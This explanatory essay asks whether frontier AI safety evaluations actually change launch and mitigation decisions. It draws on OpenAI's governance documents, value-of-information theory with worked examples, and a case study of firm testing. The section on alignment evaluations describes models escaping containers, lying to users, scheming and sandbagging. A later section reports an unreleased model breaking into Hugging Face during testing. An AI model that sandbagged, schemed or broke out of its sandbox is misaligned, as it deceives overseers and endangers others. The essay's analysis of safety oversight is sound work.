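# Whether AI safety evaluation results would change deployment and mitigation decisions

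## Safety evaluations and the decisions they are meant to inform

A safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold, to inform a judgement about risk. Developers of the most capable models run these tests before a launch. In a 2023 paper on safety practice at these companies, the UK government gave the usual reason, which is that evaluations can "inform better decisions about training, securing, and deploying" models. Suppose that a week before a launch, a test shows that the model can coach a beginner through making a pathogen, or a tester gets past its filters in an afternoon. The launch date is public and customers are waiting. The question is whether the developer would delay the launch or strengthen the safeguards because of the result.

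The models at issue are frontier models, roughly the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. That definition shifts as models improve, and lawmakers wanted a more stable one. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's AI Act both rely on the amount of computing power used in training, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document on how the company complies with the two laws, adopts their definitions. OpenAI's own rules don't use the computing thresholds. They apply to every frontier model the company plans to release, and also to some things few people would call a launch, such as a powerful new agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) for staff use only, or a change to an old model that lets customers train it further. A deployment decision, the choice of whether, when, to whom and in what form to make a model available, can therefore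 come up well before launch or long after it.

### Three kinds of evaluation

Some evaluations measure dangerous capabilities, meaning how much harm the model could help a person do, or could do unaided. Biology is the standard example. OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), gives the example of tests by domain experts that cover a biological weapon from the first idea through acquiring and growing the agent to releasing it. Some questions concern troubleshooting laboratory work. Testers also check whether the model can use relevant tools, for instance to order precursor materials online. To measure the worst case, they run the model at its highest settings, with the best supporting software they can find, in a version that almost never refuses a request. Even then, OpenAI treats the score as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to draw out more of the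 same model's capabilities.

A bad result in these evaluations is evidence that the model has reached a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will act. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that is Critical in cybersecurity as one that, given suitable tools and access, can discover unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, with nobody guiding each step.

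Evaluations of safeguards assume that the model could do harm and measure how hard it is for a user to make it do so. A safeguard, or mitigation, is a measure that lowers risk without cancelling the model, such as filters, monitoring, restricted access or training the model to refuse. The usual test is red teaming, in which people or programs attack the safeguards as a real adversary would, often by looking for jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat the model's refusals. OpenAI suggests measuring how often attackers succeed on a given budget, how many accounts a red-teamer can open without detection, and how long the company takes to patch a new jailbreak. It used to test safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the safeguarded model, but has since dropped that approach as flawed. Those tests can overstate how well safeguards work, because a model that refuses every question on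 a biology exam may still answer one of them after it has been reworded ten times.

The remaining kind concerns alignment, meaning whether the model does what people intend. Testers put the model in a realistic situation, often with a task to finish and some opportunity to misbehave, and watch what it does. OpenAI's examples of bad signs include a model trying to escape its container (the sealed-off computing environment in which it runs) and a model lying to appease a user. Outside organisations also run some of these tests, and according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), those that examined GPT-5 looked for deception and for scheming, where a model hides that it is pursuing its own aims. OpenAI let several outside groups read the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, because sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) may show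 only there. Sandbagging is an alignment problem that also makes the other tests unreliable, since a sandbagging model would get a reassuringly low score in biology.

### What a result could change

Launching on schedule and scrapping the model are the two ends of a fairly long menu. Between a developer's first training run and its last customer, a bad result could affect any of these choices:

- Release as planned. The developer judges the result tolerable, or judges that the safeguards already in place deal with it.
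- Release with added safeguards, such as filters on requests and answers, human review of suspicious conversations, or tighter security against theft of the model.
- Release to selected users. The developer checks who its customers are, starts with those it trusts and widens the group in steps while watching for abuse.
- Delay, to finish a safeguard or run more tests.
- Retraining. The developer can train the model to refuse more firmly, or try to erase specific dangerous knowledge from it. Either way it has a somewhat different model afterwards and may need to test again.
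- Cancellation. The model never goes out.
- Limits on internal use. The company's own staff lose access, or keep it only under monitoring.
- A pause in training, until the developer has protections fit for what the model is becoming.

Internal use and training are easy to overlook because they have no launch date. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the concern at the first two stages is mostly the model's own behaviour. A misaligned model with access to a company's systems can do damage before any customer uses it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, recommends in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*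 (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. An evaluation finished in launch week comes too late to inform most of these decisions, because training is over by then and staff may have been using the model for some time.

A developer can also combine these choices, for example by delaying a fortnight, adding a filter and then releasing to selected users. Some choices burden the developer far more than others, which influences what advisers tend to ask for. Under OpenAI's framework, advisers will try to recommend steps "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" that still reduce the risk. This seems sensible, since there is no reason to cancel a model if a filter would reduce the risk enough. But anyone who looks only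 for cancelled launches will miss most of the influence that evaluations could have. Evaluations will often lead to a modest change in the safeguards, which is hard to spot from outside.

### Who decides

At OpenAI, safety test results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has not crossed a threshold and recommend nothing further, or it can ask for deeper and slower tests, such as laboratory studies or expert red teaming. If it concludes that the model has crossed a threshold, the company also needs a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways the harm could happen, the safeguard against each, how well those safeguards work, and how much risk remains. Based on that report, the group may recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and recommend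 stronger ones or different conditions of release. The process has a fast track for urgent risks.

The group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision on whether to launch and accept the remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair to one-year terms, which it can renew. Leadership can decide without the group, and OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster", presumably so that nobody can stall a launch by withholding advice.

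The board of directors is responsible for oversight. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI (2025) described a stronger power in an update for the Paris AI summit, two months before it published the current framework, saying that the committee had the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were settled.

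A bad result passes through people who can advise against a launch, a person who can launch anyway, and people who can choose to step in afterwards. An override is a decision to proceed against the rule or the evaluators' advice, and this arrangement allows it. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to take that power away from leadership. OpenAI's defenders could point to an unusual constraint on its board. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure as a for-profit public benefit corporation, they obtained a commitment that directors would consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. This is a real concession, but it affects a particular launch only if the board takes up the decision.

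It is unclear how long the arrangement will last. OpenAI's 2026 governance document still refers readers to it, but in August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because the old text no longer fits the systems it is building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In that breach, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during testing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which produces the evidence, in July, but the company denies this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

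### Safety frameworks and system cards

The Preparedness Framework is a safety framework, meaning a developer's published policy that links capability thresholds to safeguards and decisions. Others include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The first safety framework dates from September 2023. Around the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined them later. However, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted only twelve published frameworks by December 2025.

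All twelve frameworks cover safeguards on deployment. Nine include conditions for halting deployment, eight include conditions for halting development, and six include both. Only Cohere's has neither, so a bad evaluation result could lead to a halt under the other eleven. How precise the conditions are, and how much discretion they leave, depends on each framework's wording. Most of the companies adopted their frameworks voluntarily, but California now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one.

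Developers publish system cards with their models, usually at launch, to report which tests they ran and what they found, whereas their safety frameworks state what they intend to do. OpenAI has promised that for major deployments it will disclose the scope of its testing, the results for each category of risk it tracks, its reasoning for the deployment decision and, for a model beyond the High threshold, the safeguards. It reserves the right to redact or summarise, for instance to protect intellectual property. The cards often include summaries of outside tests, and OpenAI reviews what the outside testers want to publish themselves.

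Because a system card comes out with the model, readers learn the evaluation results and the company's decision together, after the decision has been made. They can see what the company found and what it did, but it is much harder to tell from the card whether the company would have done the same if the results had been worse.

### Measuring risk and changing a decision

People often confuse two reasons to be unimpressed by a safety evaluation. The more familiar is that the test measures risk badly, which calls for a better test. The model may be deliberately underperforming, the testers may be less inventive than real attackers, or the danger may be one that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a model trained for long-running tasks met new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations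 did not capture.

The other reason is that the result would not change what anyone does. Suppose the company would launch next week with the same filters and the same customers whether the model failed every biology question or answered them all. Even a flawless biology test would then have no effect on the launch. On the view that information is valuable to a decision-maker only if it could change a choice, the test would have no value for that decision. By contrast, a crude test can matter a good deal if a bad score reliably delays or stops a launch.

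OpenAI's account of its external testing shows how easily better measurement can be mistaken for influence on decisions. The account is meant partly to explain how outside assessments have shaped the company's deployment decisions. For gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) OpenAI released for anyone to download, outside reviewers checked the company's estimate of what a malicious user could do by training the model further, and OpenAI changed its method in response to their comments. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biology experts tried their own scenarios and scored how much the models would help a novice, and those scores went into the overall assessment. These are good reasons to think the measurements improved, but OpenAI does not say in that account whether it would have released any of these models differently if the experts' findings had been worse.

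## Why information has value only if it can change a choice

Decision theorists define the value of information as the expected gain from choosing after seeing a result instead of before, leaving out the cost of getting the result. Under some fairly strong assumptions, they can prove that this value is never negative, and that it is zero exactly when the result would make no difference to the choice. Between the 1920s and the 1960s, several people found versions of the proof for quite different purposes, often without knowing of one another.

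### From Ramsey to Good

In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes asked whether, if two probabilities are equal, we should prefer to act on the one that rests on more knowledge. He suspected that the amount of knowledge mattered but found the question "highly perplexing". Frank Ramsey, a young Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, answered it in two unpublished manuscript pages. The philosopher Brian Skyrms found them in 1986.

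In *The Value of Knowledge* (1990), Skyrms reconstructs Ramsey's argument about a person who has to act without knowing whether a certain statement is true. Ramsey plotted the payoff this person can expect from their best action against the probability they give the statement. The curve sags in the middle because people who are nearly certain can pick an action that suits the facts, while people in between have to compromise. Evidence moves the person to one of two other points on the curve, one on either side of where they started. Before they know which, their expected payoff lies on the straight line joining those two points, which runs above the curve because the curve sags. The evidence is worth the height of the line above the curve at the person's starting probability.

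Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published the first version of this argument in 1931. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) illustrates it with coins drawn from a bag. The coins are fair on average, but red ones land heads 80% of the time and blue ones 30%. Somebody who sees the colour before each toss can bet differently on red and blue, while somebody who doesn't has to place the same bet every time. The person who sees the colour can always copy the other's bet, so they expect to do at least as well. Leonard Savage proved a general form of the argument in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

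These writers wanted to know why more evidence is better, while statisticians at business schools wanted to know how much a firm should pay for it. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, first published in 1961, Raiffa and Schlaifer (2000) set out to make the theory of utility and subjective probability usable for the economics of sampling. A firm that might inspect a batch of goods before buying it can first work out what it would do after each possible finding and how much that would gain. It then compares the average gain with the cost of the inspection.

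Ronald Howard gave the idea its best-known example in "Information Value Theory" (1966). He objected that Claude Shannon's theory of communication measures information by probabilities alone, so losing all your assets in the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally informative if they are equally probable. Howard instead asked what a decision-maker would pay for the information. In his example, which *The Fair Price to Pay a Spy* retells, a construction company is bidding for a government contract that will go to the lowest sealed bid, and the problem is how much it should pay a spy to reveal the lowest competing bid.

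The value of information depends on how it would change the company's bid. Suppose the company's own cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere from 0 to 2. Without more information, the company's best bid is 1.25 and its expected profit is about 0.28. If the spy reveals the rival bid, the company can slightly undercut it whenever that is profitable, and its expected profit doubles. If an accountant instead reveals the company's exact cost, its expected profit rises by only about 0.01. The company may have been just as curious about its own cost, but knowing it shifts the bid only slightly, to between 1 and 1.5.

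Philosophers usually cite the version in I. J. Good's "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967). Good was replying to A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should bet on a horse using everything we know about the race rather than only the fact that the champion jockey is riding, since each probability is correct relative to its own evidence. Good answered that a person who maximises expected payoff will always do at least as well, on average, by looking at free evidence before choosing.

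### The formula and the proof

The value of a test is the expected best payoff after the result, minus the best expected payoff before it:

Value = Σ P(result) × [best expected payoff given that result] − [best expected payoff without the test]

The sum runs over all the results the test could give. Both halves of the formula involve averaging over what might be true and picking the best action, but the order differs. With the test, the chooser picks after learning the result and the formula then averages over results, whereas without it the chooser has to average first and pick once.

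The value can't be negative, for the following reasons.

1. Call the action that looks best before the test A. After any result the chooser can still take A, so the best payoff they can then expect is at least what A offers given that result.
2. Average over the results, weighting each by its probability. The chooser's expected payoff with the test is at least the average of what A offers after each result.
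3. That average equals A's expected payoff before the test. A result can raise or lower the chooser's probability of danger, but the rises and falls balance out in advance, because otherwise the chooser should already have changed their mind.
4. So the chooser expects to do at least as well with the test as without it.

The proof also shows when the test has no value. The test's value is a weighted sum of gaps, where each gap is how far the best action after a given result beats A. No gap can be negative, so the sum is zero only if every gap is zero, meaning A is still best (or tied for best) after every result that could occur. Conversely, if one action is best after every possible result, it must have been best beforehand, and the test gains nothing. Graham Oddie's *Conditionalization, cogency, and cognitive value* (1997) states the rule for experimenters that a free experiment is strictly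 worth doing if and only if at least one possible outcome could alter your choice.

The value of information is an average calculated before the result comes in. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, shows how true evidence can still leave a person worse off. Suppose the weather is equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying in is worth 8 whatever happens, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. You would stay in. Then you learn, correctly, that it isn't raining, so you go out, but it turns out to be windy and you get 6 instead of 8. An evaluation that leads to a bad decision on one occasion may therefore still have been worth running.

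### A test before a launch

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 4% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous model would do 100 units of harm if released without safeguards and 15 with them. The safeguards themselves do 5 units of harm whether or not the model is dangerous, because they slow the product down and annoy honest customers. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

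Without a test, releasing the model as it is has an expected loss of 4 (4% of 100). Releasing it with safeguards has an expected loss of 5.6 (5 for the safeguards plus 4% of 15), so the developer releases the model as it is. Safeguards prevent 85 of harm if the model is dangerous and add a loss of 5 whether or not it is, so they are worth using once the probability of danger exceeds the switching point of 5/85, or 5.9%.

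Suppose the developer now has a test that flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 40 are dangerous, and the test flags 32 of those along with 96 of the 960 safe ones. So 32 of the 128 flagged models, or 25%, are dangerous. That is far above the switching point, so the developer applies the safeguards to flagged models. Among the 872 models that pass, 8 are dangerous, or 0.9%, and the developer ships all 872 as they are.

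The safeguards prevent 85 of harm in each of the 32 dangerous models flagged, or 2,720 in total. They cost 5 for each of the 128 flagged models, or 640. The net gain is 2,080 over 1,000 launches, so the test is worth 2.08 per launch. (The formula gives the same answer, since the expected loss falls from 4 to 1.92.) A perfect test would flag all 40 dangerous models and no others, and it would be worth 3.2 per launch. Howard imagined buying this kind of information from a clairvoyant. No evaluation can be worth more than a perfect test, so if one costs 4 to run, the developer can tell from the 4% chance of danger and the payoffs alone that it isn't worth running for this launch.

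Suppose the test wrongly flags 60% of safe models instead of 10%. It still catches 32 of the 40 dangerous ones, but now it flags 576 safe ones as well. The chance of danger is 32 in 608, or 5.3%, after a flag and 8 in 392, or 2.0%, after a pass. The test still carries information, because a flag raises the chance of danger and a pass lowers it. But 5.3% is below the switching point, so the developer should ship the model as it is after either result, and the test is worth nothing. With these payoffs, the test loses all its value once the false-alarm rate reaches about 53%.

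Ramsey's curve shows the difference between the two tests. In this example it consists of two straight lines, one for shipping as it is and one for shipping with safeguards, which meet in a kink at 5.9%. The sharper test moves the developer's estimate to 0.9% or 25%, on either side of the kink, and a line between those two points runs 2.08 above the curve at 4%. The noisier test moves the estimate to 2.0% or 5.3%. Both points are on the same straight section, so the line between them lies on the curve.

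Much also depends on what the developer believed before the test. Here is the sharper test again, with other starting probabilities of danger:

| Chance of danger before the test | Choice without the test | Value of the test | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | as it is | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1% | as it is | 0.15 | 0.8 |
| 4% | as it is | 2.08 | 3.2 |
| 5.9% | indifferent | 3.29 | 4.71 |
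| 10% | with safeguards | 2.45 | 4.5 |
| 20% | with safeguards | 0.4 | 4 |
| 30% | with safeguards | 0 | 3.5 |

When there are two possible facts and two actions, any test is most valuable at the switching point, where the developer is indifferent between the actions and even weak evidence would decide the choice. A test is worth nothing to a developer who is already certain, and it can be worth more the closer their belief is to the switching point.

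A developer who starts out thinking there is a 0.5% chance that the model is dangerous will raise that estimate to only 3.9% after a flag, and will ship the model as it is. A developer who starts at 30% will still think the chance is 9% after a pass, and will keep the safeguards on. Both are acting reasonably given their starting estimates, though an outsider who started at 4% might well disagree. A developer's confidence before the test can therefore matter as much as the quality of the test.

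In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved a general result on comparing tests. According to *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one test is more informative than another, in Blackwell's sense, if the other is just a noisier version of it. Every ideal chooser, whatever their prior beliefs and payoffs, will then value the more informative test at least as much. The two tests above are related in this way, since randomly turning one in seven of the sharper test's flags into passes, and four in seven of its passes into flags, produces the noisier test. But improving an evaluation may not help an ideal chooser. Both tests are worth nothing to the developer who starts at 0.5%.

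The value of 2.08 leaves out the cost of testing. Pettigrew subtracts the direct cost, then compares the remainder with the value of whatever else the staff could do. A test that changes what it measures is harder to handle. Skyrms gives an example from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry until it is needed. When Abbott asks if he is sure it's dry, Costello answers that he lit it a little while ago to make sure. Safety evaluations can go wrong in a similar way, since the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing.

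### One decision-maker

The theorem makes two claims, and the first assumes much more than the second. The first, that information never has negative value, assumes an ideal chooser with settled probabilities and payoffs. The second is that a test is worth nothing if the choice stays the same, which holds whatever the probabilities are. If the developer would ship with the same safeguards after every result, a dangerous model does as much harm as it would have done without the test. Most objections to the theorem are objections to the first claim.

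In the proof, one person sees the result, revises their beliefs correctly and then picks the best action. Skyrms points out that this person must also know in advance that they will do so. Someone who interprets every result correctly but then picks the worst available action would be better off avoiding information. At an AI company, different people may see the result, interpret it and choose the action, as testers, advisers and the chief executive do at OpenAI.

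The split can make information harmful. Suppose a company follows the rule "add safeguards after every flag" and runs the noisier test. Over 1,000 launches, the rule puts safeguards on 608 models, which costs 3,040 and prevents 2,720 of harm. The company is 0.32 worse off per launch than if it had never run the test. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) proves that more informative data can leave a decision maker worse off if they follow a fixed rule that isn't optimal. Blackwell's guarantee doesn't apply in that case because it covers people who choose optimally given the data.

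The people involved may also disagree about the odds. If the evaluators start at 4% and the chief executive at 0.5%, the same flag raises their estimates to 25% and 3.9%, respectively. The evaluators would then add safeguards, but the chief executive won't. By the evaluators' reckoning, the test would be worth 2.08 if they made the decision, but it is worth nothing because the chief executive makes it.

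Information can also leave everyone worse off once other people respond to it, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971. For example, two farmers who would have insured each other against drought can no longer do so after a perfect forecast, because nobody will insure the farmer whose fields are going to be dry. A developer might similarly worry that publishing a test result would help attackers or alarm investors.

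These are good objections to the claim that free information never hurts. They weaken the zero condition much less, since it only needs restating in terms of the person who actually decides. A test's value depends on what that person will do after each result, which may be quite different from what an ideal chooser would do. If the person will do the same thing whatever the result, the test has no value for the launch decision, however wise the evaluators are. It may still be useful to rivals, regulators or customers, but only by changing their choices.

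### Known payoffs

Nobody could defend exact values of 100 for the harm from a dangerous model or 15 for the reduced harm, because the harm could range from a few embarrassing headlines to a great many deaths. That uncertainty alone is not a good reason for developers to dismiss the calculation and run whatever tests they can.

But the figures only need to be accurate enough to show which side of the switching point each result falls on. Suppose safeguards always remove 85% of the harm. If the harm is anywhere between about 24 and 640, a developer using the sharper test would add safeguards after a flag and none after a pass. A developer who can't tell whether the harm is 50 or 500 would therefore make the same choices either way.

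The conclusion that the noisier test is worthless is more sensitive to the payoffs. If the harm is 200, the switching point falls to 2.9%, and the developer would put safeguards on by default. A pass lowers the chance of danger to 2.0%, which justifies leaving them off, so the test is now worth 0.6. Anyone who dismisses an evaluation as worthless should therefore check whether it stays worthless when the payoffs change. Payoffs do change in practice, for instance when competition makes delay more expensive or when most of the harm would fall on other people.

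Developers may not even know what they want. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, note that standard decision theory assumes an agent with fixed options and settled values, which real people and institutions often lack. They keep most of the theory and prove that pausing to refine one's values has positive expected value under broad conditions, just as gathering evidence does. They conclude that a rational agent should refine first and then maximise. For a developer, this would mean deciding how bad various harms are before running tests for them. That seems like good advice, although the theorem assumes that the pause uses no time or other resources. When it does, the agent should stop refining once the expected gain no longer justifies their use.

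The probabilities are at least as doubtful as the payoffs. The 4% is a guess, and some respectable theories of choice allow people to treat guesses differently from known odds. Pettigrew discusses Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In both cases they choose the bet whose odds they know. Pettigrew shows that anyone with both preferences will, in at least one of the two choices, pay to avoid learning whether the ball is yellow. The chance that a new model is dangerous is much more like the unknown mixture than like the 30 red balls, so a cautious developer could have a coherent reason to refuse free information. But even this developer gains nothing from a test that would not change any of its choices.

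### A complete list of actions

So far the developer has had two options, but real developers have more. Adding an option can raise or lower the value of a test.

Suppose there is also a light filter that costs 1 and cuts the harm from a dangerous model to 40. At a 4% chance that the model is dangerous, the filter has an expected loss of 2.6, which beats both of the original options, so the developer uses it by default. The sharper test still leads to full safeguards after a flag and none after a pass, but its value falls from 2.08 to 0.68 because the default is now better. If the only middle option is instead a more expensive and weaker filter, costing 2 and cutting the harm to 50, the noisier test becomes useful. A flag, which puts the chance of danger at 5.3%, now justifies the filter and a pass does not, so the test is worth 0.38.

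The economics literature has the same finding in general form. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (De Lara, 2026) finds that one decision problem makes every possible piece of information more valuable than another problem does only if it amounts to that other problem plus a separate, independent decision. Adding options to an existing decision has no systematic effect on the value of information.

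A sharper objection comes from Ramsey's note, in which a person chooses a setting on a continuous scale and the best setting shifts whenever the probability does. Any relevant evidence then has some value, so no informative test is worthless. On this view, the test in the example is worthless only because the developer has just two options. Developers do have some adjustable settings, such as how strict a filter is or how many users are in the first wave, and a move from 4% to 5.3% could justify changing one of them slightly. But the payoff hardly changes close to the best setting, so the gains are usually tiny, and a test that only ever leads to small adjustments is unlikely to be worth what it costs to run.

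The objection that bothers practitioners most is probably that a test can reveal options nobody had listed. A red-teamer who gets past the filters also learns which method worked, and that may suggest a simple fix. The exercise could have no value if judged only against the options already listed, but it would be silly to skip it for that reason.

The usual reply is to add an entry to the list for actions that nobody has thought of yet. London and Mohseni do this by treating new options as finer versions of a catch-all. The value of the red-teaming then still comes from a changed choice, the choice to apply the fix. Suppose that studying the flagged models leads to a free repair that removes the harm entirely for one in four of the dangerous ones. With the noisier test, this saves 100 on each of 8 models out of 1,000, so the test is worth an average of 0.8 per model, minus the cost of the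 study. I think this reply is correct, but it is easy to abuse, since almost any test might give somebody an idea. It is convincing only if the developer can say roughly how often tests of this kind have led to fixes, and if somebody is free to apply one before the launch.

### Knowledge for its own sake

The theorem counts only the payoffs of actions, but people also value knowledge apart from anything they do with it. In *Epistemic values and the value of learning*, Myrvold defends the idea that a state of belief can have value in itself. Oddie proved a version of the theorem for this kind of value. As Pettigrew summarises it, gathering evidence never makes your beliefs less accurate in expectation, and very often makes them more accurate.

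In the example, the error of the developer's belief can be measured as the squared difference between the probability they assign to the model being dangerous and the truth, which is 1 if the model is dangerous and 0 if it is safe. The sharper test reduces the expected error by about 17%, and the noisier one by less than 1%. By this measure, the noisier test slightly improves the developer's beliefs, even though it was worthless for the launch decision. If accuracy is good in itself, the claim that information has value only if it can change a choice is false as it stands.

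A defender of the statement can accept this and narrow the claim to say that information has value *for a decision* only if it can change that decision. Developers and governments present safety evaluations as ways to inform decisions, so the narrower claim is the one that matters for evaluations. Someone who defends an evaluation only because it improves our beliefs gives up that justification, and would have to compare the evaluation with any other research that teaches us as much for the same money.

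Much of the knowledge that people seem to seek for its own sake is useful for some later decision. A company may ignore a biology result at this launch and still use it when choosing what to remove from the next model's training data, or how closely to guard the weights. Pettigrew shows that the theorem still holds when people don't know which decision they will face, as long as they also take account of which one it is once they find out. A developer therefore needn't name the exact decision that a test is for, but it does need to think it is reasonably likely to face a decision that the result could change. The test is worth less today the further off and less likely that decision is.

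## Evaluations with no action attached

An attached action is a specific step that a named person or body will take if an evaluation gives a stated result. Many safety evaluations have no attached action. They can still be useful, because a chief executive who sees an alarming score may delay a launch without having promised to. But if nobody has decided on the response in advance, outsiders can't tell what a bad result would lead to, and the developer may not know either until the result arrives shortly before launch.

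### How a test ends up with no action

In many cases nobody has set a threshold for action. The summary at the start of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes some results that are worse than those of the previous model, Claude Opus 5. The new model gave harmless answers to single requests slightly less often, with the decline mainly on illegal substances. In longer conversations it did better on biological weapons but worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. Anthropic gives no score alongside these results at which it would have added a safeguard or held the model back.

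OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists evaluations "used to assess" whether the models have High or Critical capabilities under a separate heading from "additional informational assessments". Calling the latter "informational" is candid, but the label doesn't specify who will use the information or for what.

Crossing a threshold sometimes changes very little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarises a scheme with five levels of risk, apparently NVIDIA's. When a model moves from level 2 to level 3, the only certain change is that engineering teams document their evaluation results and mitigations, and somebody reviews these periodically. No approval is required until level 4, when a business unit leader must give it.

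A result may also never reach anyone with authority. At levels 1 and 2 of the same scheme, the only stated step is for engineering teams to document the results. That makes sense for low-risk models, since leaders can't read everything, but if the engineers rate a model too low, the people who could overrule them may never find out. In the running example, where a model has a 4% chance of being dangerous, the sharper test was worth 2.08 per launch. If one flag in four never reaches the person who decides, the test is worth 1.56.

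Results that arrive after release can still be useful. Suppose half the harm from a dangerous model, and half the cost of the safeguards, would come after the result. The developer can add safeguards for the remaining period, so the sharper test is worth 1.04. If the developer has already published the model's weights, it can't add a filter to other people's copies, so the test is worth nothing for that decision. If staff use the model before the public does, the result has to arrive even earlier.

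Finally, the developer may apply the same safeguards whatever the test shows. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, describes the safeguards for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as those for earlier GPT-5 models. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the biological safeguards it had already applied to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Neither case proves that the tests had no influence. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 could help with known biological or chemical weapons but not with novel ones, and a finding that it could help with novel ones might well have led to stronger safeguards. It is harder to see what a somewhat lower score would have changed, unless Anthropic was willing to remove safeguards. In cybersecurity, by contrast, Anthropic chose a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks because of the model's capabilities.

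Applying safeguards whatever the test shows can be the right decision, as it was for the developer who started at a 30% chance of danger. For a developer who starts at 4%, always applying them gives an expected loss of 5.6 per launch, compared with 1.92 if it followed the sharper test. In both cases, the developer shouldn't cite the test as a reason for the safeguards.

### A firm that tested every fortnight

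*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studies micro1, a firm that had many findings but few occasions to act on them. The firm recruits people for AI training and other remote work, and its AI agent Zara interviews candidates by video. Reviewers checked whether the interviews ran properly. This tested reliability rather than danger, but the reasoning applies to both.

Zhang and Esposito start with a small model, from which they derive four propositions. The agent's reliability drifts in ways the firm can't see, and each failed interview costs money. Engineers can repair the agent to raise its reliability, up to some limit, and an evaluation gives the firm a noisy reading of the agent's current reliability.

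Evaluation has no value unless repairs depend on it. If engineers can't make repairs, or if they follow a schedule fixed in advance, evaluation doesn't make the agent any more reliable. The firm bears the same failure costs and also pays for the evaluation. This extends the zero condition from a single launch to a stream of decisions. Zhang and Esposito conclude that a firm can't judge its evaluation budget separately from its repair budget.

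The value also depends on how many repairs the firm can make. Suppose the agent has two suspect components. One is fine and the other will cost the firm 10 if nobody repairs it, but the firm has no idea which is which. Each repair costs 1.

| Repairs the firm can make | Expected gain without a test | Gain with a perfect test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
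| 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 |

Knowing which of two repairs is needed helps a firm most when it can make only one. If it has time for both, it can make both without testing, so the test only spares it the unnecessary repair.

The other two propositions concern measurement. If sampling error is small, the best interval between evaluations is roughly √(2c/κq), where c is the cost of an evaluation, κ is how much the firm loses by misjudging the agent's reliability, and q is how fast that reliability drifts, measured as the variance of its weekly change. If the firm changes its reviewers, raw scores will shift as if the agent had changed.

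Between late March and late August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, on nine aspects such as delays, interruptions and sound quality. Zhang and Esposito combined these scores with the firm's log of software changes and, from May, with daily counts of support tickets. A reviewer who joined in May scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the reviewer who had been there from the start. The raw averages showed no improvement over the period, but after correcting for differences between reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found a rise of 0.53. Their estimate of drift is much less certain. It suggests that after about five weeks without an evaluation, the firm could no longer have told whether a change as large as the one around its April release had happened, but the plausible range is one to 21 weeks.

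Findings arrived every fortnight, but the firm changed the production version only three times in five months, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. Zhang and Esposito think the firm lacked repairs more than it lacked information. The rate of critical failures, such as sound and picture falling permanently out of sync, rose from 2.8% in late March to 6.3% in early May, which they interpret as a problem the firm had found but not yet repaired.

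That reading is not quite convincing. The failure rate began to fall in May, two months before the next release, so something other than a logged release must have brought it down. Zhang and Esposito list possible causes of unexplained movement, including a change outside the log, an unannounced update by the company that supplies the underlying model, and a different mix of candidates. They also acknowledge that a policy of bundling many changes into a few releases would produce the same pattern without any shortage of engineers.

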